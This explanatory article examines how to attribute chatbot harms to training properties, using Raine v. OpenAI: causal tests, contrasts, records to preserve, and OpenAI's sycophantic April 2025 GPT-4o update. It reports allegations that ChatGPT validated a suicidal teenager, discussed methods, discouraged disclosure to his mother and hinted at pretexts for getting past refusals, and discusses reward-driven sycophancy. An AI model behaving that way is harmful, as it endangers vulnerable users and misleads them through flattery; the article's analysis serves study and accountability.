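# Attributing a chatbot harm to a specific property of the model's training

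## The question and the case of Raine v. OpenAI

Attributing a chatbot harm to a training property means showing that some aspect of how a company trained its model injured a particular person. A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, and a chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT is a product that lets people talk to one. "Training property" can mean either a feature of how the company trained the model or a lasting tendency that the training gave it. The question matters in practice because families in the United States have been suing chatbot companies since 2024 over suicides and mental breakdowns, and every such suit needs an explanation of what went wrong. Some people blame the model's tendency to agree with its users, while others blame the method the company used to shape the model's behaviour, or the user who got past the safeguards.

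All of these explanations appear in *Raine v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit over the death of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old from California, in April 2025. No court has decided the case, so most of what the public knows about his conversations with ChatGPT comes from the two sides' lawyers.

### How a company makes a chatbot

Development starts with pretraining. The company collects an enormous amount of text, and a training program adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the model gives a higher probability to each next word fragment in the text. In symbols, the program lowers the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over the whole text, where xₜ is the fragment at position t. The resulting model can continue almost any kind of writing, including medical advice, flattery and abuse, and has no consistent style.

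The company then fine-tunes the model by further adjusting its parameters so that it imitates good answers to typical requests, which people have written or selected. The next stage uses preference ratings, for which raters compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one. Commonly, a separate reward model is fitted to these ratings. It gives each answer a score r, fitted so that the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Training then adjusts the chatbot's parameters to make answers with high scores more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The formula has no term for truth or the user's welfare, so they affect the scores only so far as the raters cared about them.

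Two more layers lie outside the model's parameters. The first is the system prompt, text the company places before the conversation with instructions on tone and conduct. The product can also add stored notes about the user there. The second is a set of separate safeguard programs that score messages for danger and can block a reply, end a conversation or alert a person. A company can change either layer without retraining the model, so a bad reply does not by itself show that training was at fault.

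Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. Training on human preference ratings is an obvious possible cause, since people often like to hear that they are right, but fine-tuning examples or a line in the system prompt can produce the same behaviour. The alignment method is the procedure a company uses to shape a model's behaviour, such as training on those ratings. Circumvention happens after training, during a conversation, when a user gets a response that the company meant its safeguards to prevent, whether or not the user intended to.

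More than one of these candidates can apply at once. Training on ratings may leave a model sycophantic, and a sycophantic model may give way more easily when a user pushes against a refusal. People who blame the training method, the flattery or the user could therefore all be describing the same exchange.

### What such a claim asserts

Blaming a harm on a property of a model's training means claiming that a training choice gave the model a tendency, that the tendency produced certain replies in the conversation, that those replies changed what the user believed or did, and that those beliefs or acts led to the harm.

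Each link needs its own evidence. Connecting a training choice with a tendency requires comparing models with different training. Connecting the tendency with the replies requires the conversation log and evidence of how a different model would have answered. Evidence for the link from the replies to the user's beliefs and acts comes from what the user wrote at the time, what family and friends saw, and what else the user was reading and going through. The last link, from the acts to the harm, is often the easiest to establish, though it still requires medical or forensic evidence.

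An investigator cannot tell from a laboratory finding that a model flatters people whether flattery shaped its replies in a particular conversation. A transcript, however terrible, also does not show which part of the training produced those replies, if any did. Uncertainty accumulates across the four links as well: to use invented numbers, an investigator who is 80 per cent sure of each link, given the ones before it, should be only about 41 per cent sure of the whole chain, because 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41.

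Courts and epidemiologists also distinguish general causation, whether a factor can cause a kind of harm in anyone, from specific causation, whether it caused this harm to this person. Smoking can cause lung cancer, but a particular smoker's cancer may have another cause, since people who never smoked get lung cancer too. Suicide raises the same difficulty because it had many causes before chatbots existed, and those causes still affect people who use chatbots.

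Statisticians draw a related distinction between asking what a cause will do and asking what caused an outcome that has already happened. In an invented experiment, 1,000 distressed people use a flattering chatbot and 1,000 use a plainer one. Thirty users of the flattering chatbot have a crisis, compared with ten users of the plainer one. This is good evidence for deciding which version to release, since the flattering one adds about 20 crises per thousand users. But the experiment can't establish whether flattery caused the crisis of any particular user among the thirty, because nobody observed what would have happened to her with the plainer chatbot. A lawsuit over a death always raises this second kind of question, about what caused the harm to one person.

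### The death and the complaint

Adam Raine began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mostly for schoolwork, and died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August 2025. Their lawyers said from the start that they would prove OpenAI had rushed the chatbot to market for profit (Arshad, 2025, *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*). Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, from October 2025, is the family's fullest account. It pleads defective design and failure to warn, each under strict liability and negligence, along with unfair business practices, wrongful death and a claim on behalf of the son's estate.

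The parents allege that ChatGPT went from helping their son with homework to being his closest confidant within a few months. They say he began writing to it about anxiety and emptiness in late autumn 2024, and that by January 2025 it was giving him information about suicide methods. He told it about four attempts between 22 March and 4 April. When he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans where his family would find it and stop him, ChatGPT urged him not to. It also offered to help with a farewell letter. In their last conversation, the parents allege, it gave him technical information about the method he then used.

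Edelson PC also reports that Adam Raine mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. It says OpenAI's moderation system, a separate safeguard of the kind described above, flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 per cent confidence. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than twenty a week by April 2025. No conversation ended because of them, although ChatGPT automatically refused requests for copyrighted text. If those figures are right, they are strong evidence that OpenAI could have intervened. They are much weaker evidence about the model's training, since a company can fail to connect a warning system to any action, however it trained the model.

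The allegation closest to training concerns OpenAI's written rules for the model. Guidelines from 2022 required the model to refuse requests for content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts acts of self-harm". On 8 May 2024, OpenAI replaced the guidelines with a document called the Model Spec. Five days later it launched GPT-4o, the model Adam Raine used. Under the Model Spec, when mental health came up, the assistant was to give users room to feel heard, encourage them to seek support, offer crisis resources where applicable, and "not change or quit the conversation". In a revision dated 12 February 2025, OpenAI moved suicide and self-harm from the list of disallowed content to a section on taking extra care in risky situations. Raine's parents contend that these changes replaced a firm refusal with an instruction to keep talking, and that OpenAI made them to hold users' attention.

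The passages the firm quotes support a narrower claim. The 2022 rule covers requests for certain kinds of content, and the firm's claim that it barred "any discussion" of suicide is doubtful. The 2025 text still included the rule that the model "must not encourage or enable self-harm". If the replies in the complaint are genuine, several broke the rule in force at the time, and the model's failure to follow that rule needs explaining at least as much as the change of rule does. By the parents' own account, the chatbot was already discussing suicide methods in January 2025, so the February revision cannot have caused those replies, though the May 2024 change could have.

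Editing a document also does nothing to a model until the company trains the model on the new rules or places them in the system prompt, a step Edelson PC leaves out when it writes of "reprogramming." eWeek's *OpenAI Sued By Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports that, before the suit, a member of OpenAI's safety team told the *New York Times* that the company had deliberately trained ChatGPT not to cut off a user who brings up suicide, because doing so is jarring, and to keep the conversation going while pointing to helplines. The remark supports the claim that OpenAI trained the model to stay in such conversations, but not the claim that it trained the model to validate what the user said in them.

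Sycophancy has a smaller place in the pleading than in much of the public argument. The parents list five features that they say fostered dependence: sycophancy, persistent memory, humanlike mannerisms, a push towards longer exchanges and round-the-clock availability. When their lawyers specify the design defects that were "a substantial factor" in the death, they name conflicting directives, the lack of an automatic shutdown for self-harm conversations, and features that maximise engagement. Sycophancy is covered only as one of the engagement features. The parents could therefore win without showing that sycophancy, separately from the rest of the product, made the difference. An investigator who blames sycophancy in particular would have to show this.

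### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025. It called Adam Raine's death a tragedy and asserted that the full chat history shows the death "was not caused by ChatGPT", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). To support this, OpenAI cites chats in which, by its count, ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also says he wrote in the chats that he had shown significant risk factors for self-harm, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he used ChatGPT. OpenAI adds that in his last weeks he told ChatGPT he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted, as reported in MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025).

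OpenAI also pleads misuse. According to Gizmodo, the company says the teenager used ChatGPT without the parental permission its terms require of minors, used it for suicide and self-harm, which the terms forbid, and bypassed its safety measures. OpenAI attributes the harm at least partly to his "failure to heed warnings, obtain help, or otherwise exercise reasonable care" and to other people's failure to respond to his distress, according to 1001rss' *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was faulting the boy for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". The misuse plea is also a causal claim, because it presents his bypassing of the safety measures as a cause of the harm, while his parents attribute the harm to ChatGPT's design.

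In response, the parents allege that one of the chatbot's replies suggested the kind of pretext under which it would keep answering, and that the same reply acknowledged that their son might be asking for personal reasons. If the log shows this, the model contributed to the circumvention.

OpenAI seems to have conceded nothing in its pleadings. Particle.news' *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen’s Suicide*, a digest of press coverage, describes the filing as a general denial, which in California disputes every material allegation in a complaint. The digest also lists a defence under Section 230, the federal statute that protects online services from liability for what other people post.

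OpenAI has admitted more outside court. On the day the parents sued, it published a blog post acknowledging that its safeguards work better in short exchanges, and that over a long one "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". Edelson PC pairs this admission with two test results from the documentation for GPT-5, a later model. On requests for self-harm instructions, GPT-4o had a perfect score when testers asked one question at a time, but scored 73.5 per cent in conversations of several turns. Together, the post and the results are good evidence of a general weakness in GPT-4o during longer conversations, which is relevant because Adam Raine's conversations ran to hours a day. Surprisingly, the parents play this down, calling the talk of degradation a distraction from the removal of the refusal rule and saying that the chatbot often gave no warning even in a first exchange.

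The lawyers also quote OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI was describing an update it released in late April 2025, after Adam Raine had died. The admission shows that the company's training could produce sycophancy, but it doesn't cover the version he used.

### Common ground and the missing transcript

The two sides agree on several facts but dispute what they mean. OpenAI stresses that Adam Raine's suicidal thoughts were years old, and the amended complaint quotes him as writing that he had been suicidal since he was about eleven. OpenAI also stresses that ChatGPT referred him to help, and his parents concede that replies to his most urgent messages contained "gentle suggestions to reach out for help", after which the conversation carried on. A long history of suicidal thoughts makes it more likely that he would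 have been in danger without ChatGPT. But a validating chatbot might also push someone with that history to act on those thoughts, so the history doesn't settle the question for either side. Even a hundred referrals prove little without knowing how the conversation continued after each one.

Attributing the harm to a specific property of the model's training requires the full log of Raine's chats. OpenAI objected in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the original complaint contained "selective portions of his chats that require more context", and said it had given the court the transcripts under seal. According to an update on the same page, the family had chosen by 17 December 2025 to keep only part of the transcripts sealed.

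Selection matters here, and the amended complaint contains an example. Its account of the final exchange cuts off the chatbot's message after a passage that treats the wish to die as a response to exhaustion. Some sixty paragraphs later, the lawyers quote more of the same message, which continues, "But before you lean into anything final", and then invites him to talk. The complaint also dates one conversation to five days before the death in one place and to 10 April, the day before the death, in another. The quoted replies are no less disturbing for this, but an investigator cannot rely on the pleadings to establish which reply came before which act.

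### The coordinated cases

Seven other cases against OpenAI followed in November 2025, and the lawyers who brought them petitioned for a single judge to handle them together with *Raine*. Judge Stephen M. Murphy granted the petition in the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), dated 3 February 2026, and joined twelve cases under the title *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding (JCCP) 5431. OpenAI had supported coordination, while the Raines and First County Bank, the plaintiff in another of the cases, had opposed it. Murphy also stayed all twelve cases until a coordination trial judge took over, which halted new discovery motions and challenges to the pleadings.

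The petitioners mainly argued that common issues outweigh individual ones because the cases involve the same defendants and the same version of the same product. This is persuasive for general causation, since experts could argue once for all the cases what GPT-4o tended to do, why it did so and whether such behaviour can harm people. Specific causation is harder to combine, because each of the dead and injured had their own history and chat log. Even if a court found that GPT-4o was dangerously sycophantic, each family would still have to prove what it did to their relative.

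Progress since then has been procedural. By August 2026 the cases were before Judge Ethan P. Schulman, and Microsoft was a defendant alongside OpenAI. Schulman approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs, with four co-lead counsel, a liaison counsel and a six-member steering committee, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). On 14 October, eight state attorneys general announced separate suits against OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that many of the states' accusations resemble earlier ones against Meta. On 16 October, Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents several of the plaintiffs, announced three new suits in San Francisco. By 1 December the coordinated proceeding had grown to 33 lawsuits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family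 Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), though that count comes from a single local news site.

No court appears to have ruled on causation in these cases by early December 2026. Late that year, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described the families as still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible at all.

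## Stating the causal claim and checking it against the record

Anyone who says that sycophancy caused Adam Raine's death is comparing what happened with an alternative that didn't happen, called the contrast. The claim has no definite meaning until they state the contrast. Two contrasts can give opposite answers about whether sycophancy caused the same death.

*From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (Dawid, Musio and Fienberg, 2016) explains the idea with the example of Ann, who takes an aspirin for a headache and feels better within half an hour. Her two potential responses are R₁, whether the headache goes away if she takes the aspirin, and R₀, whether it goes away if she doesn't (1 for yes, 0 for no). She took it and recovered, so R₁ = 1. The aspirin cured her only if R₀ = 0, but nobody can observe R₀ because she took the aspirin.

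Ann's case has one obvious alternative, taking no aspirin, but a chatbot case has several, each with its own unobserved outcome. Suppose a user died after using a chatbot. He would have lived if he had used no chatbot, or one that refused to discuss methods, but he would still have died if he had used a less flattering chatbot that answered the same questions. In that case, the chatbot and its failure to refuse both caused his death, but its sycophancy did not.

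### Four contrasts for *Raine*

OpenAI's defence is mostly about what would have happened without a chatbot. It cites evidence that Adam Raine had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, but the full chat log on which the company relies covers only what happened when he had ChatGPT. An investigator also has to say what Raine would have done with the time he spent on it, which by March 2025 came to 3.7 hours a day on Edelson PC's figures. He might have used another chatbot or a search engine, or talked to someone. If he would have lived without ChatGPT, that finding counts against the whole product, including its information, its memory and its availability at four in the morning, and doesn't single out anything about its training.

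Testing the role of sycophancy requires comparing the model with a version that is less inclined to validate users but has the same memory, rules and factual knowledge. When he talked about timing his death by the school calendar, ChatGPT replied, "That makes complete sense." A less sycophantic model would presumably have disputed this. It might still have answered his technical questions, since a model can answer a question without agreeing with the person who asks it. The causal claim therefore depends on how much of the harm came from validation and how much from information. The claim also needs to specify how much less sycophantic the comparison model is, such as by naming an earlier version or a score on a particular test.

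His parents' lawyers at Edelson PC prefer a third alternative, a model with a firmer refusal rule. They argue that this was feasible because ChatGPT had refused such requests for years and still refused requests for copyrighted material. Several different rules would count as firmer, and they may not all have had the same effect on him. A model could decline the dangerous content and carry on talking, which would have removed the technical answers but left the messages about being his only real friend. It could end the conversation, which would have removed both, at the risk of leaving a distressed boy with nobody to talk to that night. Or it could give a fixed reply that it isn't human and that he should contact someone he trusts or a crisis line. The lawyers report that a group of clinicians recommended roughly this last rule in an open letter in September 2025.

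The last alternative is a model aligned by another method. OpenAI says in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that during training it scores answers on whether they are correct, safe, in line with the Model Spec and liked by users. A different method might leave out users' approval or have clinicians rate the answers. Either change would probably alter many tendencies at once, including how the model refuses, so a better outcome wouldn't show which tendency had mattered. The other method might also produce an equally sycophantic model.

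### Why the choice is partly a matter of policy

Investigators can't use statistics to decide which contrast to use. Dawid and colleagues show this with governments' lawsuits against tobacco companies over the cost of treating smokers. The companies could argue that smokers die earlier, so smoking saves health services money. That might be correct as a prediction about a world with less smoking, but courts have usually refused to hear the argument. As a matter of policy, they compare the actual world with a hypothetical one in which everybody lives exactly as long as they really did, but in better health because they smoked less.

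Similar choices come up with chatbots. Suppose OpenAI argued that without ChatGPT a user would have gone to a rival that was just as bad. If the contrast allows for the rival, ChatGPT made no difference. A court might well disallow that argument, since otherwise every company in a careless industry could defend itself by pointing to the others. ChatGPT's suggestions to call a crisis line raise a problem closer to the tobacco one. A world without ChatGPT would also lack them, so someone has to decide whether the company gets credit for them when the complaint is about its other replies.

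The legal claim also narrows the choice of comparison. For the failure-to-warn claims in *Raine*, the comparison is with the same chatbot sold with adequate warnings. Edelson PC says those warnings would have let Adam Raine's parents prevent or monitor his use. These claims could succeed without any finding about training.

Once someone has fixed the contrast, whether the harm would still have happened is a factual question, even if the answer is hard to get. But each side may pick its contrast after seeing which one suits it. An investigator should therefore write the contrast down before looking at the evidence for it, and give a reason for choosing it.

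### A method and the tendency it produces

"RLHF" (reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for training on preference ratings) and sycophancy can both be causes of the same harm, because the training method can produce the sycophantic tendency that leads to the harmful replies. Just as an accident investigator who finds that worn brakes caused a crash hasn't cleared the garage that skipped the service, a finding that sycophancy caused the harm doesn't clear the method that produced it.

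The training method may be a cause of the harm even if sycophancy isn't, for example because it left the model with weak refusals. Sycophantic replies may also come from the system prompt or from stored notes about the user, in which case sycophancy is a cause and the method may not be. To separate these possibilities, an investigator would compare the actual model with one trained by a different method but equally sycophantic, and with one trained by the same method and then corrected for sycophancy. If only the corrected model replies differently, any effect the method had on the replies came through the sycophancy it produced.

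### When more than one cause would have been enough

The test so far has been the one lawyers call "but-for," under which a factor caused the harm if the harm would not have happened without it. This test works for Ann's aspirin and most ordinary accidents, but it fails when two causes are present and either alone would have been enough.

Suppose a model is sycophantic and has instructions never to leave a conversation, and either property is enough to make it give a dangerous reply. Removing only one would not prevent the reply, so neither property counts as a cause under the but-for test, even though removing both would prevent it. A company could therefore escape blame for one bad design choice by pointing to another. Courts have ways to avoid this result, such as California's rule that a cause must be a substantial factor in the harm.

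The legal scholar Richard Wright developed a more exact repair, the NESS test. Under this test, a factor is a cause if it was a *necessary element of a sufficient set*, meaning a set of conditions that were all actually present and together were enough for the outcome. In the example, a set containing the user's question and the model's sycophancy, but not the instruction, is enough to produce the reply. Without the sycophancy, that set would no longer be enough, so the sycophancy was a cause. The same reasoning applies to a set with the instruction in place of the sycophancy, so the instruction was also a cause.

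The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl reach a similar result with equations. Their definition of an actual cause starts from a model of the situation, which lists the variables and says how each depends on the others. X is then an actual cause of Y under three conditions:

- X and Y both happened.
- There is some way of holding other variables fixed so that changing X would have changed Y.
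- X contains nothing superfluous, so no smaller part of it would meet the second condition.

Their original version lets the investigator hold other variables, within limits, at values they did not actually have. Setting K to 0 makes S decisive, so sycophancy is a cause by itself. Halpern's later version allows only the variables' actual values. With K held at 1, changing S alone would not prevent the reply, so the cause is S and K together, and sycophancy is part of a cause. In practice, an investigator using either version would write much the same thing, that both properties contributed and that fixing only one would not have prevented the reply.

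Holding things at their actual values helps most when a second cause would have produced the same harm but never took effect. In another invented case, a user acts on a chatbot's reply on Monday night. Without the reply, he would have done the same thing after reading a forum message on Tuesday. The harm would have happened anyway, so the reply is not a cause under the but-for test. Under Halpern and Pearl's definition, the investigator holds fixed the fact that he never read the forum message and removes the chatbot's reply. No harm follows, so the reply was a cause. This is a fair answer to the argument that a user "would have found it elsewhere", though that argument may still matter when a court decides on damages.

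One could also rescue the but-for test by describing the outcome more exactly, as harm on Monday rather than just harm, but then almost anything that changes when the harm happens becomes a cause. Still, the description of the outcome matters in *Raine*. Edelson PC quotes a ChatGPT reply from the last night that referred back to a date Adam Raine had set in August. Had he lived past 11 April, someone might have found out and helped him in the nearly four months before the August date. A claim about his death should specify whether it concerns his dying at all or his dying in April, because the evidence for the two could differ.

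All these tests are easier to apply to equations than to people. NESS requires sufficient conditions, and hardly anything is strictly sufficient for a suicide. Chatbots are unpredictable too. They usually choose each word fragment partly at random, so the same model might answer the same message safely on another try. "A less sycophantic model would have replied differently" is therefore a claim about probabilities. The tests also take the equations as given. In the invented example, we assume that sycophancy is enough to produce the reply, but in a real case someone has to find out whether it is.

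### The circular inference

A causal claim can't be proved wrong if its only evidence is the behavior it is supposed to explain. People often make this mistake when they infer the cause from the transcript alone. Someone reads the terrible replies, concludes that the model was sycophantic, and then explains the replies by its sycophancy.

One of the worst replies in the complaint shows how little an explanation based on sycophancy rules out. When Adam Raine wrote that he wanted to leave a sign for his family to find, ChatGPT urged him not to. A model that simply agreed with its user would have supported the idea, which might have saved him. One can still call the reply sycophantic because it flattered him by treating the conversation as uniquely intimate. But if "sycophancy" explains both agreement and disagreement, it is only a name for bad replies. Another tendency, such as prolonging the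 conversation, might explain the reply better.

Edelson PC's lawyers similarly match his last conversations to three steps they find in the February 2025 Model Spec: acknowledge the feeling, reassure the user and keep talking. The match is fairly good, but many sympathetic people also respond to distress this way. So did ChatGPT in December 2024, when it told him there was "absolutely no shame" in his feelings and that many people find comfort in imagining an escape. That reply, like the January ones about methods, came before the February revision, so the resemblance alone can't show which rules, if any, produced the later replies.

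Investigators can avoid circular reasoning by measuring the tendency without using the harmful conversation. Testers would write their own prompts, fix the scoring rules in advance and run the prompts on the exact version of the model involved, along with at least one other model for comparison. A good design changes only the opinion the user expresses, so a model that agrees with opposite opinions is following the user. The prompts should include long conversations with distressed users, because a model that overpraises poems won't necessarily validate despair. If the model scores high, the investigator can predict how often it would give replies like those in the transcript. The transcript is a fair test of the explanation only once the investigator can make that prediction.

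OpenAI may have no such measurement for the versions Adam Raine used. In May 2025, the company admitted that its pre-release checks had included no sycophancy test until it withdrew a sycophantic update in late April. It also said it had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while" and had research under way on mirroring and emotional reliance. An investigator should ask for records of those discussions and the research results, which would at least be independent of this one transcript.

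### The record to secure

Testing any of these claims depends on records that people can lose, overwrite or delete. The most important are these.

| Record | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|
| Full chat logs with times | What each side wrote, in what order, and which acts followed |
| Exact model version behind each reply | Which rounds of training could have shaped the reply |
| Stored memory on each date | What the model had been given about the user from earlier chats |
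| System prompt on each date | Whether an instruction, rather than training, could explain the reply |
| Safeguard flags and scores | What the separate safety programs detected, and when |
| Retained weights (the model's parameters) | Whether anyone can still test the model itself |

Families often don't know at first that the logs matter. Raine (2025) told the US Senate that his family got into his son's phone about a week after the boy's death, expecting to find bullying or trouble on social media. Investigators should preserve the device and the account together, because either may hold data the other lacks. They should also ask the company separately for deleted chats and for replies the user had the chatbot regenerate.

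The name "GPT-4o" doesn't identify a specific version of the model. By 2 May 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in under a year, each with new training after pretraining. Adam Raine used ChatGPT regularly for seven of those months, so he may have talked to several models under one name. OpenAI also tests candidate models on a small share of users before release, so two people writing on the same day can get replies from different models. Only OpenAI's records for Raine's account can show which models he used.

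Memory and the system prompt matter because they can produce behavior that looks like an effect of training. According to Edelson PC, ChatGPT's memory was on by default, he left it on, and the stored notes included his age and his description of ChatGPT as his "primary lifeline". The lawyers argue that the model used these notes to keep him engaged, and elsewhere that its programming made it ignore the accumulated evidence of danger. Both could be true of different replies, but to check, an investigator would need the notes as they were on each date. OpenAI has said that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse, though it has no evidence of a broad effect. The company also edited the system prompt late on a Sunday night in April 2025 to curb the sycophantic update, before it had restored the old model.

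The safeguard flags come from another set of programs. The parents say that the moderation system gave the last image their son uploaded a self-harm score of 0 per cent, and that OpenAI had advertised up to 99.8 per cent accuracy in detecting such content. If so, that failure was the classifier's, not the chatbot's. Edelson PC presents the scores as OpenAI's own records from the time. This is worth confirming, because if someone ran the logs through the moderation tool later, a different version might have given different scores.

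Without the weights, nobody can measure the old model's sycophancy or test an altered copy of it. The weights may still exist. When OpenAI withdrew the April update, it restored the previous version within about a day, so it still had those weights more than two weeks after Adam Raine's death. Unless OpenAI had released another update between his death and the April one, this was also the model he used at the end. Lawyers should ask for that exact version to be preserved.

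### What excerpts and counts leave out

In March 2025 Adam Raine told ChatGPT that it was his only friend, except perhaps for his brother. ChatGPT answered that his brother had only met the version of Adam that Adam let him see, a reply that is among the most quoted in the case. Tuquero (2025), a reporter who saw parts of the transcripts, found that the full reply was 384 words long, of which the complaint quotes 39. The quoted words are bad either way, but the other 345 could contain advice to confide in his brother or more remarks like the quoted one, and these would support quite different accounts of what the model was doing.

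Counts can mislead as badly as excerpts, even though they look more objective. The parents' lawyers stress that ChatGPT mentioned suicide "six times more often" than the son did. But ChatGPT writes much more than its users do. His message about his brother was 32 words long, and the reply was twelve times that length. If that exchange was typical, ChatGPT mentioned suicide about half as often per word as he did. It may not have been typical, and a proper comparison needs the total number of words on each side. The count also covers harmless and even helpful mentions, presumably including every time ChatGPT gave him the name of a suicide hotline.

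OpenAI's figure of more than 100 referrals covers a broad category, which Tuquero's summary of the filing describes as directions to "crisis resources and trusted individuals". Free Press Journal's *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT Right Before Ending His Own* reports that the *Washington Post* counted 74 warnings against suicide in account data the family's lawyers had shared with the newspaper. The two figures needn't conflict, since a suggestion to talk to a friend may count as a referral but not as a warning. The *Post* also counted 243 mentions by ChatGPT of one suicide method, while Edelson PC counts 42 "discussions" of it. One discussion can contain many mentions, so an investigator can't tell from the totals whether anyone has miscounted.

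The total also doesn't show what ChatGPT said after each referral. On 27 March, after he reported a suicide attempt, ChatGPT suggested medical attention. A few hours later it told him it was "honestly wise" not to open up to his mother about his pain. OpenAI's 100 referrals may well include the first message, even though the second is among the parents' best evidence. The total also lacks a denominator. Dividing it by the 377 messages that the moderation system flagged gives about 27 per cent, which is meaningful only if the referrals were replies to flagged messages, and some of the flagged messages may be ChatGPT's own.

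A more useful count would start from each message in which he disclosed suicidal thoughts or plans. Two people working separately would record whether the reply referred him to help, gave him dangerous information or discouraged him from telling someone. They would also record what he wrote and did next. They would agree on definitions beforehand and report how often they disagreed. This takes longer than searching for a word, but it would bear on causation because it would connect each reply with what followed.

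### The timing test

The easiest check on a causal claim is whether the supposed cause came first. OpenAI began releasing its sycophantic GPT-4o update on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Adam Raine had died on 11 April, so the released update can't have caused his death. The admission his parents' lawyers quote, from OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, is about that same update.

Because OpenAI tests candidate models on a few users before release, the user could have talked to some form of the update before 24 April. Nothing suggests this happened, and the version records for his account would show whether it did.

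If the case fails the timing test, the update can't have caused the harm, but sycophancy still might have, because earlier versions may have had the same tendency to a lesser degree. OpenAI wrote that the update made the model "noticeably more sycophantic", which suggests that the previous version may already have been somewhat sycophantic, as do the company's earlier internal discussions of the risk. However, OpenAI also described the version it restored as more balanced. Neither statement is a measurement, so finding out requires testing the restored version, if that is the one he used, rather than relying on evidence about the update.

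The same check is harder to apply to the refusal rule because Edelson PC gives two dates for its removal. The lawyers say May 2024 in their account of the facts and February 2025 in the design-defect claim. If May 2024 is right, he never used ChatGPT regularly under the old rule, so his log has no baseline for comparison, and an investigator would have to look at other users or older models. If the decisive change came in February 2025, his log should show a difference in how ChatGPT answered similar messages before and after that date.

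The lawyers offer a before-and-after comparison for February. They say his use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, after the new rules were in place. The order fits their claim, but his crisis was also getting worse over those months, and a person in a worsening crisis may turn to a chatbot more often whatever its rules. Two monthly figures can't separate the effect of the rules from the effect of the crisis. Daily figures might, if they showed his use jumping soon after the new rules reached the model he was using, especially if other distressed users' use jumped at the same time. The rules may have reached that model weeks before or after the date printed on the Model Spec, so the comparison would need the actual date.

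## Showing that training produced the behaviour

If a causal claim passes the timing test, the investigator can next examine its first link, which is whether the alleged training choice made the model behave this way in general. Experiments on the model can settle this, though a single conversation can't. The best experiments need material that usually only the company has, such as the training data and saved copies of the model from different points in its training.

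### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released and withdrew in late April 2025. The update came too late to affect Adam Raine, but OpenAI explained in some detail how it thought the training had gone wrong, which companies rarely do.

During training, OpenAI scores a model's answers with several reward signals. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings people give ChatGPT's replies, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Users' ratings probably made the shift towards sycophancy larger, because people sometimes favour agreeable answers.

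A new signal can do this without anyone altering the old one. Suppose, for example, that the primary signal gives a frank answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0 and 1.0. Training on the primary signal alone favours the frank answer. If the company now gives the primary signal 70 per cent of the weight and the ratings 30 per cent, the frank answer scores 0.70 and the flattering one 0.72, so training starts to favour flattery.

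OpenAI released the update even though some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt "slightly off". Nobody had specifically asked them to look for sycophancy. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model liked it. But the user trial was a poor safeguard against sycophancy because it partly relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of approval OpenAI had just trained the model to win.

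OpenAI's account is strong evidence that the update as a whole made GPT-4o more sycophantic. The company could compare two versions of the same product, and the behaviour became obvious within days of the switch. The model's behaviour after the rollback is slightly weaker evidence, because OpenAI had already changed the system prompt to curb the sycophancy.

The account is much weaker evidence that the thumbs-up signal in particular caused the behaviour. In its first statement, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Three days later, in what it called an early assessment, it said that each change had looked beneficial individually but that each "may have played a part" in combination. Neither statement reports the obvious experiment of training the same update without the thumbs-up signal.

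OpenAI may already have most of what that experiment needs. It says it often tests many small training adjustments independently before combining them in one model. If it kept those separate models, an investigator could score each one for sycophancy. If OpenAI randomly assigned users to the old and new models in its user trial, as companies usually do, anyone with the conversation logs could also count each model's sycophantic replies.

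### Comparing checkpoints

A checkpoint is a copy of a model's parameters saved during training. If the checkpoint saved after a training stage is more sycophantic than the one saved before it, something in that stage probably caused the increase. Comparing these checkpoints gives better evidence than comparing two companies' models, which differ in many other ways.

Researchers have long suspected that preference training makes chatbots sycophantic. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma and colleagues, 2023) found that people and reward models often prefer well-written sycophantic answers, so training on those preferences could produce sycophancy. However, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) describes the evidence that it does so as mostly observational. Some early results also counted against this explanation. According to *Locating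 Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026), Ethan Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that large models already agreed with users' opinions after pretraining, and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency.

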